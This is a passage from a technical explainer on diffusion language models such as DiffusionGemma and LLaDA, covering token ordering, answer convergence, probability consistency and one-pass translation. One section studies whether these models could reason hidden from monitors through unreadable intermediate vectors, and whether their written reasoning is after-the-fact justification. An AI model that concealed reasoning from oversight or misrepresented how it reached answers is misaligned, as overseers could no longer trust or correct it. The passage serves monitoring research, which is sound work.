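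Their remedy weakens the parts of the feedback that repeat what the text already contains, and also corrects the size and direction of each step. On LangFlow, a continuous model, it cut the perplexity of text written in eight steps from 531 to 62. On another model, ELF-B, weakening the feedback alone lowered perplexity from 74 to 67, while correcting the steps alone lowered it to 50, so the feedback causes less of the problem than the errors in the steps.

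DiffusionGemma also runs for few steps, but these results may not apply to it because its canvas repeats the previous prediction only at positions where the sampler accepted a token.

### How much computation happens between readable states?

The vectors also matter for oversight, because developers increasingly check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before an answer, or by having another model read it. This works only if the important steps appear in the text. An autoregressive model has to produce a token after every pass, whereas DiffusionGemma can pass vectors through up to 48 steps before it finishes a canvas.

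Engels and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, measured this difference using opaque serial depth. They treat the model and its sampler as one large circuit and mark every point whose contents people can read. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of calculations that passes through no marked point. It counts only steps that must happen one after another, so a network doesn't score higher for doing many calculations at once.

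| Model | Opaque serial depth (upper bound) | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the state between steps is unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |
| DiffusionGemma, if that state is readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |

The middle figure assumes all 48 steps. Most runs stop after 12 to 16, so the usual depth would be about a third as large, still many times that of Gemma 4. Whether DiffusionGemma can do much more hidden reasoning than Gemma 4 therefore depends mainly on whether people can read the vectors.

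### Can people read the vectors?

There is some reason to expect so, because each vector is a weighted average of word embeddings before it enters the small network. But the small weights in an average over 262,000 tokens could still carry a lot of information. Engels and colleagues tested this by keeping only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each position and spreading the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary.

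Keeping only the eight most likely tokens was enough to match the unmodified model on tests of programming, mathematics and science. Keeping only tokens with a probability above 3% (at most 33 per position) was also enough. The model therefore did not need the fine detail in its vectors on these tests.

A list of tokens is useful to a monitor only if the tokens mean what they appear to mean. The team therefore ran the model on 800 prompts from real users and compared the intermediate tokens with the finished text. They counted a token as explained if it matched a final token no more than ten positions away, or was one of the 50 nearest neighbours of such a token in Gemma's embeddings.

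With the 3% threshold, this explained more than 85% of the tokens even in the first steps. The criterion is loose, but at most 21 × 51 = 1,071 tokens, about 0.4% of the vocabulary, can meet it at any one position. Common words such as "the" will match by chance more than 0.4% of the time.

The top-eight rule left many more tokens unexplained, especially late in a run, when the model often gives one token nearly all the probability and the other seven are probably noise. Engels and colleagues say they can't rule out hidden reasoning in those seven. Even a token that matches the final text could have a second use that its ordinary meaning doesn't reveal.

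The result also depends on how Google built and trained this model. Loopholing's internal vector is not an average of word embeddings, so its construction doesn't tie it to particular words. Engels and colleagues warn that extensive reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its final answers, could also make the vectors harder to read.

### Monitoring the finished text

Engels and colleagues also checked whether a monitor that reads only the model's reasoning and answer works as well on DiffusionGemma as on Gemma 4. They used tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. In one kind, the testers add a hint to a question and see whether it changes the model's answer, and the monitor must detect the hint's influence. In another, every solution needs a known theorem, and the monitor looks for that theorem in the reasoning.

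The two models were about equally easy to monitor. DiffusionGemma wrote less reasoning, which usually makes monitoring harder, so the comparison if anything put it at a disadvantage. However, the team could use only six of the twelve test sets. In five of the unusable sets, at least one model hardly reacted to the change in the question. The other unusable set was the only one that tested for lying about a task, and DiffusionGemma never misbehaved in it.

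The bigger caveat, which Engels and colleagues stress, is that these answers spanned many canvases. Only finished text passes from one canvas to the next, so a long chain of reasoning becomes readable every 256 tokens, much as it would in an autoregressive model. Reasoning that fits inside one canvas might be harder to monitor, and larger canvases would hold more of it.

Reading the intermediate tokens could help, but it would take a lot of compute, because a monitor would have to process the top predictions from every step. The team also proposes a harder test, in which researchers train DiffusionGemma to plan during denoising and keep the plan out of its answer.

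### Content that disappears before the end

In one case, a monitor that saw only the final text would have missed a step. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, as in the Fibonacci sequence, and to replace the last digit of any number ending in 3 with "Gold". In the ordinary Fibonacci sequence, 5, 8, 13, 21 would become 5, 8, 1Gold, 21. The model needs the 13 to calculate the 21, but its answer must show the 13 as 1Gold.

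When DiffusionGemma succeeded, it often predicted the 3 first, worked out the following numbers, and replaced the 3 with "Gold" once those numbers had settled. When it failed, "Gold" sometimes remained the second or third most likely token and never replaced the digit. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger autoregressive model, could not do the task without writing out its reasoning.

Engels and colleagues infer from the order in which the predictions changed that the 3 is a necessary part of the calculation. Blocking the 3 to see whether the later numbers go wrong would be a stronger test. The 3 may have reached later steps as a token on the canvas, through the vectors, or both.

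The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* cites the study by Engels and colleagues as evidence that the model keeps its "algorithmic transparency", meaning that people can follow how it reaches an answer. Engels and colleagues are more cautious. They found that people can mostly read the individual states, but that it is harder to reconstruct how one state led to another when every token can change at every step.

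The model can also represent two versions of a sentence at once. When it was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, its predictions at the third step were a roughly equal mixture of a version with a one-digit answer and a version with a two-digit answer. The two-digit answer takes up one more token, which shifts everything after it one place to the right. By the next step, the predictions had settled on the shorter version. Engels and colleagues call this "sequence smearing".

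A simpler form, token smearing, occurs when the model predicts a word but not its exact position. While writing a description of a function that checks brackets, the model spread the probability of "bracket" over several neighbouring positions. It did not smear tokens when generating a Collatz sequence, in which each number follows from the one before by a fixed rule, because it could not predict the later numbers.

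Engels and colleagues find sequence smearing somewhat worrying because it resembles a search through alternatives. A monitor could see the most likely tokens at each position and still not know which of them belong to the same version of the text. But they observed it only for the spacing of words, and found no convincing case in which the model held two sentences with different meanings at once.

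The vectors can represent such a mixture, which a canvas alone can't. This makes them a second form of self-conditioning, so the model conditions on its own distributions as well as its own words. The vectors carry the model's earlier preferences into the next step without committing it to either version.

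## When does a diffusion model settle on an answer?

An autoregressive model settles each word when the sampler draws it. In a diffusion model, the preferred word for a position can stop changing long before the sampler accepts it. The sampler may accept a word before the words to its left, and some samplers can replace it later.

*Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs* (Kim and Choi, 2026) measured this last gap in LaViDa, a masked diffusion model that answers questions about pictures. On V\*Bench, a test of finding small details in photographs, the preferred answer stopped changing around step 6 of 64 on average, and the sampler accepted it around step 24.

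### The order in which DiffusionGemma accepts tokens

Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, recorded the order in which DiffusionGemma accepted tokens by logging the step at which the sampler first accepted a token at each position. They took 20 prompts from each of six task types and ran each prompt five times, which gave 600 texts.

They then compared this order with reading order, using a rank correlation that looks at all pairs of tokens:

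$$\tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{N(N-T)}}.$$

N is the number of pairs. C counts the pairs whose left token the sampler accepted first, D counts those whose right token it accepted first, and T counts those whose tokens it accepted in the same step. Strict left-to-right writing gives a value of 1, and an order unrelated to position gives about 0.

| Task | Correlation with reading order | Tokens accepted per step | Pairs accepted in the same step |
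|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.51 | 25.5 | 28% |
| Completing code | 0.43 | 23.0 | 49% |
| Writing code | 0.60 | 19.8 | 19% |
| Short factual questions | 0.46 | 5.8 | 50% |
| Open-ended requests | 0.50 | 12.6 | 11% |
| JSON | −0.04 | 8.5 | 72% |

For mathematics, these averages mean that the sampler accepted the left token first in roughly 58% of pairs and the right token first in 14%. The order is closer to reading order when tokens are grouped into longer stretches. When Asaria and colleagues grouped the tokens of the mathematics answers into stretches of 4, the correlation between stretches was 0.59, and it rose to 0.91 for stretches of 64.

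JSON, a format that stores data in labelled fields, is the exception. A person's age and surname don't depend on each other, so the model can fill in both fields at once. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* describes a similar contrast. When each of 20 binary digits depended on the two digits before it, the model filled them in roughly from left to right and took seven steps. When it applied the same rules to digits supplied in the prompt, it took four steps. But the first sequence repeats 0 1 1 throughout, so the model may have continued the pattern without working out each digit.

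### Length and structure come early

Asaria and colleagues left out the padding tokens that fill the unused end of a canvas. With padding included, the correlation fell to about −0.9, because the sampler accepts the padding first, in effect settling where the text will end before most of the words.

Engels and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked DiffusionGemma to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After a single step, the model gave padding a probability of nearly 100% at every position beyond 55, although it was still uncertain about many of the words. The finished answer had 50 tokens. If p_i is the probability that position i holds padding, the expected length is

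$$\mathbb{E}[L]=\sum_i(1-p_i).$$

For example, if p_i is 0 for the first 45 positions, 0.5 for the next 10 and 1 after that, the expected length is 45 + 5 = 50. When the team varied the number of sentences requested, the estimate after one step closely tracked the final length, and two steps later it was almost exact.

When writing code, DiffusionGemma often settled the outline first. Asked for a function that finds a particular stretch of a list, it settled the function's name, then the main loop, and then the variables and comments that appear above the loop. An autoregressive model has to name its variables before it writes the loop that uses them.

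### Accepted tokens can lose their place

In basic masked diffusion, acceptance is final, so every accepted token reduces the number of texts that the run can still produce. *HiLo-RD* (2026) writes this as

$$\mathcal{F}_{t+1}\subseteq\mathcal{F}_t,$$

where F_t is the set of texts that agree with all the tokens accepted by step t. With V tokens in the vocabulary and m masks left, the set has V^m members. Correct tokens shrink it as much as wrong ones do, so what matters is whether it still contains a correct answer.

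In DiffusionGemma, an accepted position can lose that status, so the set of positions not yet accepted can grow again. Asaria and colleagues counted 4,524 of these reversals across 600 runs, and only 220 runs had none. The average was 7.5 per run but the median was 2, so a minority of runs account for most of the reversals.

Their paper describes DiffusionGemma as a masked model in which a reversed position returns to a mask. According to Google's technical report, the model uses uniform noise, so a reversed position receives a random token instead. This doesn't affect the counts, but the counts don't measure how often the wording changed. The sampler redraws every token at each step, so a word can change while its position stays accepted, and a reversed position may get the same word back.

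### Answers that change, and answers that stick

Later reasoning corrected an earlier answer in several cases, including the arithmetic problem on which Gemma 4 committed to −1 and DiffusionGemma reached −25.

Another is the question about square numbers between 400 and 800, which Engels and colleagues told the model to answer before giving its reasoning. By step 4, the model favoured 9. Over the next three steps it filled in the square roots of the two limits, and the answer changed to 8, with much higher confidence. (The squares run from 21² = 441 to 28² = 784. Counting 400 itself would give 9.)

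In a puzzle from the technical report, a frog has to cross a 25-foot pond in hops of exactly 5 feet, but the lily pad at 20 feet sends it back to 5 feet. Gemma 4 began its answer with "Yes" and then explained why the crossing was impossible. DiffusionGemma also favoured "Yes" at first, but switched to "No" and finished in six steps.

All three problems fit in a single canvas, so the answer could still change when the reasoning appeared.

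A wrong answer sometimes persists even within one canvas. Engels and colleagues observed "lock-in", where the model settled on an answer and the words around it before its reasoning had formed, and the reasoning then failed to change the answer. Lock-in was common when a different answer would have taken up more or fewer tokens, because every later word would have had to shift, but it also happened when no shift was needed. They suggest that the model may need to stay uncertain about the answer until its reasoning has settled.

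Otherwise the answer and the reasoning may support each other, like "Japan" and "Tokyo" in Yao's example. Engels and colleagues leave open how often the model corrects itself and how often it locks in an answer.

A model's confidence only partly indicates whether the answer it settles on is right. Asaria and colleagues divided the mathematics answers into thirds by the model's average uncertainty when it accepted their tokens. The most certain third were all correct, compared with 67% of the middle third and 62% of the least certain. On factual questions, the three groups scored 88, 94 and 91%, with no clear link between certainty and accuracy.

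### How early do answers converge?

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, tracked the most likely token at every position while LLaDA 8B answered GSM8K questions. When the sampler filled masks in random order, the correct answer had appeared among these predictions by the halfway point in 97% of cases. When it accepted the most confident tokens first, which is the usual method, the figure was 24%. The runs also differed in block size, with a single block of 256 tokens for the random runs and blocks of 32 for the others. Adding the cue "Answer:" to mark where the answer should go raised the 24% to 76%.

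For these figures, Li and colleagues included only runs that ended with the correct answer, and recorded when that answer first appeared, even if it then disappeared for a while. The figures therefore don't mean that the model had solved 97% of the problems by halfway. Recording the first appearance matters most for multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, where they report 99%, because a prediction that jumped at random among four options would hit the right one after four steps on average.

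There is better evidence that early answers tend to last. Li and colleagues built a sampler, Prophet, that fills in all the remaining tokens at once when the gap in probability between the two most likely answers is large enough. It reduced the number of steps by a factor of up to 3.4 on LLaDA and Dream, with little loss of accuracy.

A model that settles on an answer in one run might still settle on a different answer in another. *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) therefore measures convergence within a run and agreement between runs separately, using 20 runs per question.

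Kim and Choi define convergence more strictly, as the step after which the preferred token always matches the run's final answer, whether or not that answer is right. They then measure how much of the text before the answer is still unwritten at that step. LaViDa filled a canvas of 128 tokens as a single block.

| Test | Answer stops changing (step) | Sampler accepts it (step) | Preceding text still unwritten when the answer stops changing |
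|---|---|---|---|
| V\*Bench | 6.4 | 23.7 | 89.4% |
| M³CoT | 0.9 | 7.6 | 98.1% |
| ScienceQA | 1.9 | 12.1 | 96.2% |

M³CoT and ScienceQA contain questions meant to require reasoning about a picture. On these tests, the share of text still unwritten when the model settled on its answer was above 95% for both right and wrong answers, so settling early does not indicate that an answer is correct.

When the answer settles depends heavily on the sampler. With blocks of 8 tokens on V\*Bench, the answer stopped changing at step 54, when only 1.7% of the preceding text was unwritten. Part of this delay occurs because Kim and Choi can't observe a preferred answer until the sampler reaches the block containing it. Although answers settled later, overall accuracy fell from 41.9% to 39.8%, mainly because more responses contained no readable answer.

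### The cost of accepting the answer first

*Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) tested whether early acceptance lowers accuracy. It compared LLaDA 8B's usual sampler, which can accept a token anywhere, with one restricted to a window of 16 positions starting at the leftmost mask. On 1,069 GSM8K questions, the restriction raised accuracy from 76.9% to 82.5%.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt widened the gap. Accuracy rose slightly to 83.2% with the restriction, but fell to 74.3% without it. The unrestricted sampler also accepted the answer before most of the reasoning in 24.5% of runs, up from 15.9% without the added instruction.

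The restriction helped most when the sampler had accepted an answer too early. Without the extra instruction, it corrected 60% of the wrong answers accepted before most of the reasoning and 16% of the other wrong answers.

Questions on which the model answers early may differ in other ways, so Yeom and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They turned 640 GSM8K questions into multiple-choice ones and reserved 280 positions for reasoning, followed by one for the answer's letter. In one condition, they kept the sampler from filling the answer position until step 140, about halfway through. In another, they delayed a reasoning token that would normally have appeared at about the same time as the answer.

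| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream 7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Delaying the answer helped all three models, while delaying another token made almost no difference. But reserving a position for the answer exaggerates the problem. Dream filled the reserved position within the first 1% of the run, whereas on ordinary mathematics problems it accepted the answer about 40% of the way through, after nearly all of its reasoning.

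Letting the model generate tokens in any order barely lowers accuracy when the canvas is large enough. On the harder MATH problems with a 512-token canvas, LLaDA 8B wrote 77% of its reasoning after the answer, and restricting the order added 8 points. With 1,024 tokens, it wrote only 2% of its reasoning after the answer, and the gain was close to zero. The restriction also did not measurably change programming scores, perhaps because a program has no short final answer that the sampler can accept separately.

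### Does a free order help with reasoning?

*The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that letting a model write in any order makes it solve fewer mathematics and programming problems in practice, even though it can still write from left to right.

Their measure is Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@k can rank two models differently than single-attempt accuracy does. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 40% chance on every problem. The first model is ahead on one attempt, 50% to 40%. With ten attempts, it still scores 50%, but the second scores 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%.

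Ni and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream. On a single attempt, free order was about as good as left-to-right order and often better. With more attempts, left-to-right order did better. After 1,024 attempts per problem on HumanEval, LLaDA had solved 21.3% of the problems only in left-to-right order and 0.6% only in free order. Larger blocks, which give the sampler more freedom, consistently lowered the score.

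Their proposed explanation concerns words such as "Therefore", "Since" and "Thus", which often decide where an argument goes next. The model's predictions for these words are usually uncertain, so a sampler that fills in the most confident predictions first skips them and generates later text. By the time it fills them in, that text has determined which word fits. Ni and colleagues call the resulting drop in uncertainty "entropy degradation".

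A drop in uncertainty at these words doesn't by itself reduce the variety of the texts. By the chain rule, the total entropy of two pieces of text A and B is the same in either order:

$$H(A)+H(B\mid A)=H(B)+H(A\mid B).$$

If the choice between "therefore" and "however" determines the conclusion, choosing the conclusion first determines the word, and both arguments remain equally likely. Rarer arguments are probably lost because the sampler is biased toward high-probability draws, which may rule those arguments out before the model reaches the word that would have introduced them.

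The variety matters for reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces it. Ni and colleagues trained LLaDA with reinforcement learning in strict left-to-right order and reached 89.1% on GSM8K, compared with 86.9% for the best diffusion-specific method they reproduced under the same conditions. The trained model could still write in parallel, and its lead over the original LLaDA on MBPP grew from 10.6 points at one token per step to 25.5 points at about five tokens per step.

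Free order does help with some tasks. Ni and colleagues cite earlier work in which it did better on Sudoku and logic puzzles, where the easiest cell to fill can be anywhere. DiffusionGemma solved no Sudoku puzzles as released, but after fine-tuning on them it solved 84% and needed about 11 steps instead of 41. An easy Sudoku cell follows from digits already on the grid, whereas the easiest words to predict in an argument may depend on a choice the model hasn't made yet.

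### Explanation or justification?

If a masked sampler can't replace accepted tokens, reasoning it writes after accepting the answer can't have produced that answer. The reasoning may be correct, but the model wrote it as an argument for an answer that was already in its input.

It is less clear whether a model has settled on an answer before accepting it. LaViDa's answers on V\*Bench stopped changing around step 6, but the text written between then and step 24 could still have changed them. An answer may have stayed the same because the reasoning supported it.

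An early answer isn't necessarily a guess, because the network may work out part of the solution before any of the reasoning is visible. Yeom and colleagues point out that each step runs the whole network on the full question, and that the order in which tokens appear doesn't reveal the order of the calculations inside it.

The delay experiment gives a rough idea of how often written reasoning changes the result. For LLaDA 8B, waiting for the reasoning turned a wrong answer into a right one on 4.5% of questions and a right answer into a wrong one on 1.2%. On the other 94%, waiting made no difference to whether the answer was right. For Dream, the figures were 18.0% and 3.6%. The reasoning therefore sometimes helps, but in most cases the model would have done equally well without waiting for it.

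Removing the reasoning gave mixed results. When Kim and Choi asked for only the letter of the answer, the accuracy of Nvidia's Nemotron Diffusion on M³CoT rose from 54.5 to 69.5%, mostly because more of its responses contained a readable answer within the 128-token limit. LaViDa's accuracy on V\*Bench fell from 39.8 to 28.8%, mostly because more of its answers were missing.

Engels and colleagues list how often DiffusionGemma reasons after the fact as an open problem, and note that diffusion makes this easier to study. If the model settles on an answer in one step and then takes many more to build a convincing explanation, it probably reached the answer by a simpler route than the one it describes.

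## Do the model's probabilities agree with one another?

A user who wants an answer without the reasoning can skip generation and read a probability from a single pass. Masked models are well suited to this. Given "The ___ ate the cheese while the cat slept", the model uses the text on both sides of the gap to assign a probability to every word that could fill it. None of that text is the model's own output, so the query passes even the strictest test of escape from conditioning on that output.

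An autoregressive model passes the same test when a user reads its probabilities for the next token, but its prediction for the second word of the example sentence uses only "The". *Reversing the text is not reversing the path* (Taguchi, 2026) explains that to use the rest of the sentence, a program has to fill the gap with each word in the vocabulary in turn, score each complete sentence and normalise the results. The masked model can give probabilities for any position in one pass.

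### Answers of more than one token

In models such as LLaDA, each blank holds exactly one token. With two blanks, a single pass returns two separate distributions, and multiplying them can make "New Angeles" as likely as "New York". One pass therefore doesn't give the probability of a phrase.

If the user supplies a list of possible answers, an autoregressive model can compute the exact probability of each one with the chain rule. In doing so, it conditions on none of its own output, because the answers came from the user.

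For a masked diffusion model, developers usually compute only a bound, because the exact probability is a sum over every possible order, and ten tokens already have 3,628,800 orders. Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026), in *DUEL*, avoid this sum for samplers that choose positions by a fixed rule, such as taking the most confident ones first. Given a particular text, such a rule can follow only one order. The scoring program replays the generation, inserts the true token wherever the sampler would have drawn one, and adds up the log-probabilities:

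$$\log p_F(x)=\sum_t\sum_{i\in F_t}\log p_\theta(x^i\mid \text{tokens revealed before step }t),$$

where F_t is the set of positions that the rule F chooses at step t. The result is exact for that sampler and takes as many passes as generation does. It requires the sampler to fill each position only once, which excludes samplers that remask or replace tokens.

Using the exact score instead of the bound raised LLaDA 8B's accuracy on all six multiple-choice tests that Turok and colleagues tried, by up to 9.7 points. It also narrowed the gap between the masked model MDLM and a matched autoregressive model. On held-out web text, MDLM's perplexity was 22.98 when measured with the bound and 21.86 with the exact score, compared with 17.54 for the autoregressive model. About a fifth of the reported gap therefore came from measuring with the bound, and the rest was a real difference between the models.

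Scoring candidate answers doesn't help when there are too many to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token answers. The model then has to generate the answer, and it conditions on its own output again unless it draws all the tokens independently in one step.

### One network, several distributions

An exact score applies to only one sampler. Turok and colleagues point out that the same network defines a different distribution for each sampling rule. These distributions would all be the same if the network were perfect and filled one position at a time, but with a trained network they may differ.

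An autoregressive model can't contradict itself in this way. Its predictions may be badly wrong, but multiplying them from left to right always gives a single joint distribution. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023) explains the difference by counting the independent numbers involved. A joint distribution over texts of L tokens, with a vocabulary of V tokens, has V^L − 1 of them, and left-to-right predictions supply exactly that many. A masked model's predictions supply L(V^L − V^(L−1)) even when only one token is masked at a time. For texts longer than one token, this is more than the joint distribution has, so the predictions can conflict.

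The joint distribution of two tokens that can each be 0 or 1 has three free numbers. A masked model predicts six, two when both tokens are masked and four when one is visible. The network learns these predictions separately, and nothing in its design makes them consistent with a single joint distribution.

Suppose a model fills in a text of two tokens, each either 0 or 1. When both tokens are blank, the model gives each a probability of 0.5 of being 1. When only the first token is visible, the second is 1 with probability 0.9 if the first is 1, and 0.1 if the first is 0. When only the second token is visible, the first is 1 with probability 0.5, whatever the second is. The probability of each text then depends on which token the sampler fills first.

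| Text | First token filled first | Second token filled first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 1 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| 1 0 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| 0 1 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| 0 0 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

Each column adds up to 1, so each order gives a valid distribution. The two tokens match 90% of the time in one order and half the time in the other. No joint distribution fits all six predictions, because two tokens must carry the same amount of information about each other.

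In the example of the two cities, the network was perfect and the error came from filling both blanks at once. Here the sampler fills one blank at a time, and there is still an error. *Path-Dependent Denoising* (Kim, 2026) separates these two sources of error and measures the second by the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two orders give. For the text "1 1", this is ln(0.45/0.25), or 0.59. For longer texts, the disagreement between any two orders is a sum of such terms, one for each swap needed to turn one order into the other. A perfect network would have no such disagreement, so people's habit of writing from left to right is not enough to cause it.

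### Measuring the disagreement

One way to test a real network is to change two words in a text, one at a time, and multiply the factors by which the probability changes. A consistent model would give the same product whichever word changes first, because both orders start and end with the same texts. In the binary example, going from "1 1" to "0 0" gives 1 × 9 = 9 if the first token changes first and 1/9 × 1 = 1/9 if the second does, so the two products differ by a factor of 81.

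Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, ran this test 300 times on each of five masked models. These were BERT (an early Google model for analysing text) and its successors. The logarithm of the disagreement averaged between 0.64 and 0.80, so the two routes typically differed by a factor of about two. GPT-2 scored exactly zero, as it had to, because it is autoregressive. The large versions of BERT and RoBERTa were slightly less consistent than the small ones.

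A zero doesn't make GPT-2 accurate. Even an untrained autoregressive model, which predicts nonsense, is perfectly consistent in this sense.

A model with inconsistent probabilities can give different answers to the same question. Young and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model trained partly to fill in masked passages. Sometimes they masked only the answer, and sometimes they also masked the last few tokens of the question, or passages within it, and supplied the missing words as the beginning of the model's output. The model had the same information in each case, but its answers under two mask patterns differed on 14% of the questions on average. Trying several patterns and keeping the answer with the highest probability often improved accuracy.

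Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023), in *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, tried to repair the inconsistency by searching for the joint distribution over two blanks whose conditional probabilities came closest to BERT's. On neighbouring words in a collection of short sentences, this distribution had a perplexity of 21.6, against 74.7 for multiplying BERT's two separate predictions. A classical formula that recovers the exact joint distribution from consistent predictions gave 589, which suggests BERT's predictions were far from consistent. The repair needed more than 28,000 passes for each pair of words, so it is impractical for whole sentences.

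Even checking for consistency is hard. *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions* (Emerson, 2026) studies the problem for predictions computed by a compact program, such as a neural network, rather than listed in a table. A single violation proves that the predictions are inconsistent, but there are exponentially many places to check. If no probability is zero, the problem is co-NP-complete, so no efficient method works in every case unless P equals NP.

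### Order dependence in LLaDA

LLaDA trained on text with every level of masking, while BERT trained only on lightly masked text, so LLaDA should handle mostly masked text better. But its probabilities still depend on the order in which it fills in the tokens.

Taguchi scored 1,000 short passages with LLaDA 8B, once from left to right and once from right to left. In all five collections of passages, the median difference favoured left to right, by 0.016 to 0.109 nats per token. On the same texts, BERT's median favoured right to left in four of the five collections, so the direction of the difference depends on the network. Other language models wrote all the passages, so human writing might give different figures.

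*Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (Yao, 2026) tested LLaDA 2.1-mini on 1,000 web texts. The model scored the same 128-token continuation of each text in several orders, one token at a time. The average log-probability was −3.00 nats per token from left to right and −3.49 in the worst order. Over 128 tokens, the average difference adds up to about 63 nats, or a factor of more than 10²⁷ in the probability assigned to the same continuation.

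The worst order was artificial. At each step it revealed the true token to which the model gave the lowest probability, which requires already knowing the text. The orders used by practical samplers would probably produce less disagreement. But Yao varied the order only within blocks of 32 tokens, so the figures leave out any disagreement between orders that cross block boundaries.

A model can assign very different probabilities to a text in two orders and still rank the right answer first in both. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) reports that masked diffusion models kept their accuracy when prompted to put the answer before the reasoning, while autoregressive models became much less accurate.

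Consistency matters more when a method combines predictions made in different directions. *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (2026) proposes that an agent choose its next action by also using a masked model to estimate how probable the task is, given the action. To treat the result as a proper probability, the paper has to assume that the model's predictions in the two directions obey Bayes' rule. They don't in the binary example, where applying Bayes' rule to the predictions for the second token gives a probability of 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 that the first token is 1 when the second is 1, but the network returns 0.5.

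### Can training make the orders agree?

The usual training loss penalises each prediction separately and never compares predictions across different orders. *Revise, Don't Freeze* (2026) describes LLaDA's loss as encouraging local consistency without enforcing consistency over a whole run. *PIG* (2026) adds that a network of limited size can't match the data in every order at once, so its accuracy will differ between orders.

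Kim suggests adding a penalty to the loss whenever two orders disagree, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't test this. The penalty would require extra computation, and Kim warns that too strong a penalty could suppress differences between orders that help the model. Torroba Hennigen and Kim's results give some reason for optimism. On the short sentences, their consistent distribution was slightly better than BERT even at predicting one word from all the others, the task BERT was trained on, though it was slightly worse on news summaries.

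Another solution is to train for a single order. *OrderGPT* (2026) lets a small model learn its own order during training, and the order it learned was almost exactly left to right, with a rank correlation of 0.997. The model had lower perplexity than an any-order model on all five test collections. Running the any-order model from left to right did not produce this gain, and gave higher perplexity than running it in a random order. A model with one order has only one joint distribution, so its probabilities can't conflict in this way, but it can't predict an arbitrary blank in one pass.

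### A likely sentence is not a true claim

Even if training removed all the inconsistency, the model's probabilities would still describe what people write rather than what is true, as in the flat-earth example. This remains so with denoising, even though the model can read the text after the blank. In "The Great Wall of China is ___ from the Moon, as every schoolchild knows", the last clause should make "visible" more likely, although the wall is not visible from the Moon.

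The blank also restricts the wording. A single mask can hold "invisible", if that is one token, but not "not visible" or "too narrow to see".

Autoregressive models assign consistent probabilities to texts, but their judgements about claims can still be inconsistent. *Latent Coherence* asked seven leading models for the probability of a claim, and also for the separate probabilities that determine it by the law of total probability. On one group of 40 questions, the direct answer differed from the calculated one by an average of 0.16 to 0.80 in log-odds, depending on the model. A difference of 0.80 would turn 50% into 69%.

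These models presumably all write from left to right, so each model's token probabilities form a single joint distribution over texts. But each question was a separate prompt, and a joint distribution doesn't require the answers to different prompts to agree. A model's token probabilities can be consistent even if they predict a writer who gives a 70% chance of rain in answer to one prompt and a 50% chance of dry weather in answer to another.

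## Can a whole text be produced in one step?

A model can answer a one-shot probability query without conditioning on its own output, but the answer is only a number. To generate text under the same condition, it would have to produce the whole text in a single pass. Researchers built generators of this kind for translation in 2017, and current ones can write 1,024 tokens in one pass. The text makes little sense so far, but it improves with a second pass that starts from the output of the first.

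### Translating a sentence in one pass

In *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Gu, Bradbury and colleagues trained a network to read a sentence and predict every word of its translation at once. They compared the simplest version to a panel of translators who each supply one word without knowing what the others chose. "Thank you" can become "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank" in German, so a model that draws the two words separately also produces "Danke Dank" and "Vielen schön". They called this parallel-sampling error the multimodality problem.

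One of their remedies was to have the network first predict, for each source word, how many words of the translation will correspond to it. These counts fix the translation's length and rough layout, which leaves fewer translations to mix up. But they can't distinguish "Danke schön" from "Vielen Dank", since "thank" becomes two words in both.

The other main remedy was distillation, training one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). An autoregressive teacher translated all the training sentences, and the student learned from these translations instead of the human ones. The teacher always translates "Thank you" in the same way, so the student has no alternative translations to mix up. Distillation added about 5 points of BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 2 to 4 points for the plan.

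The finished model took 39 milliseconds per sentence, while its teacher took 607. On a standard English–German test it scored 17.7 to the teacher's 23.5, and its translations often repeated words. *Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation with Latent Alignments* (2020) reported a score of 25.8 for single-pass translation on the same language pair. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2022), which shares its main title with the original paper, called for standard scoring and for comparisons with faster autoregressive systems, which make the speed advantage look smaller.

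This kind of distillation works by removing choices, which suits translation because one good answer is enough. DiffusionGemma's second training stage, which made its predictions more certain, is also a form of distillation. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the model acts as its own teacher and is trained to match the quality of its many-step answers in fewer steps.

### A random input that every position can read

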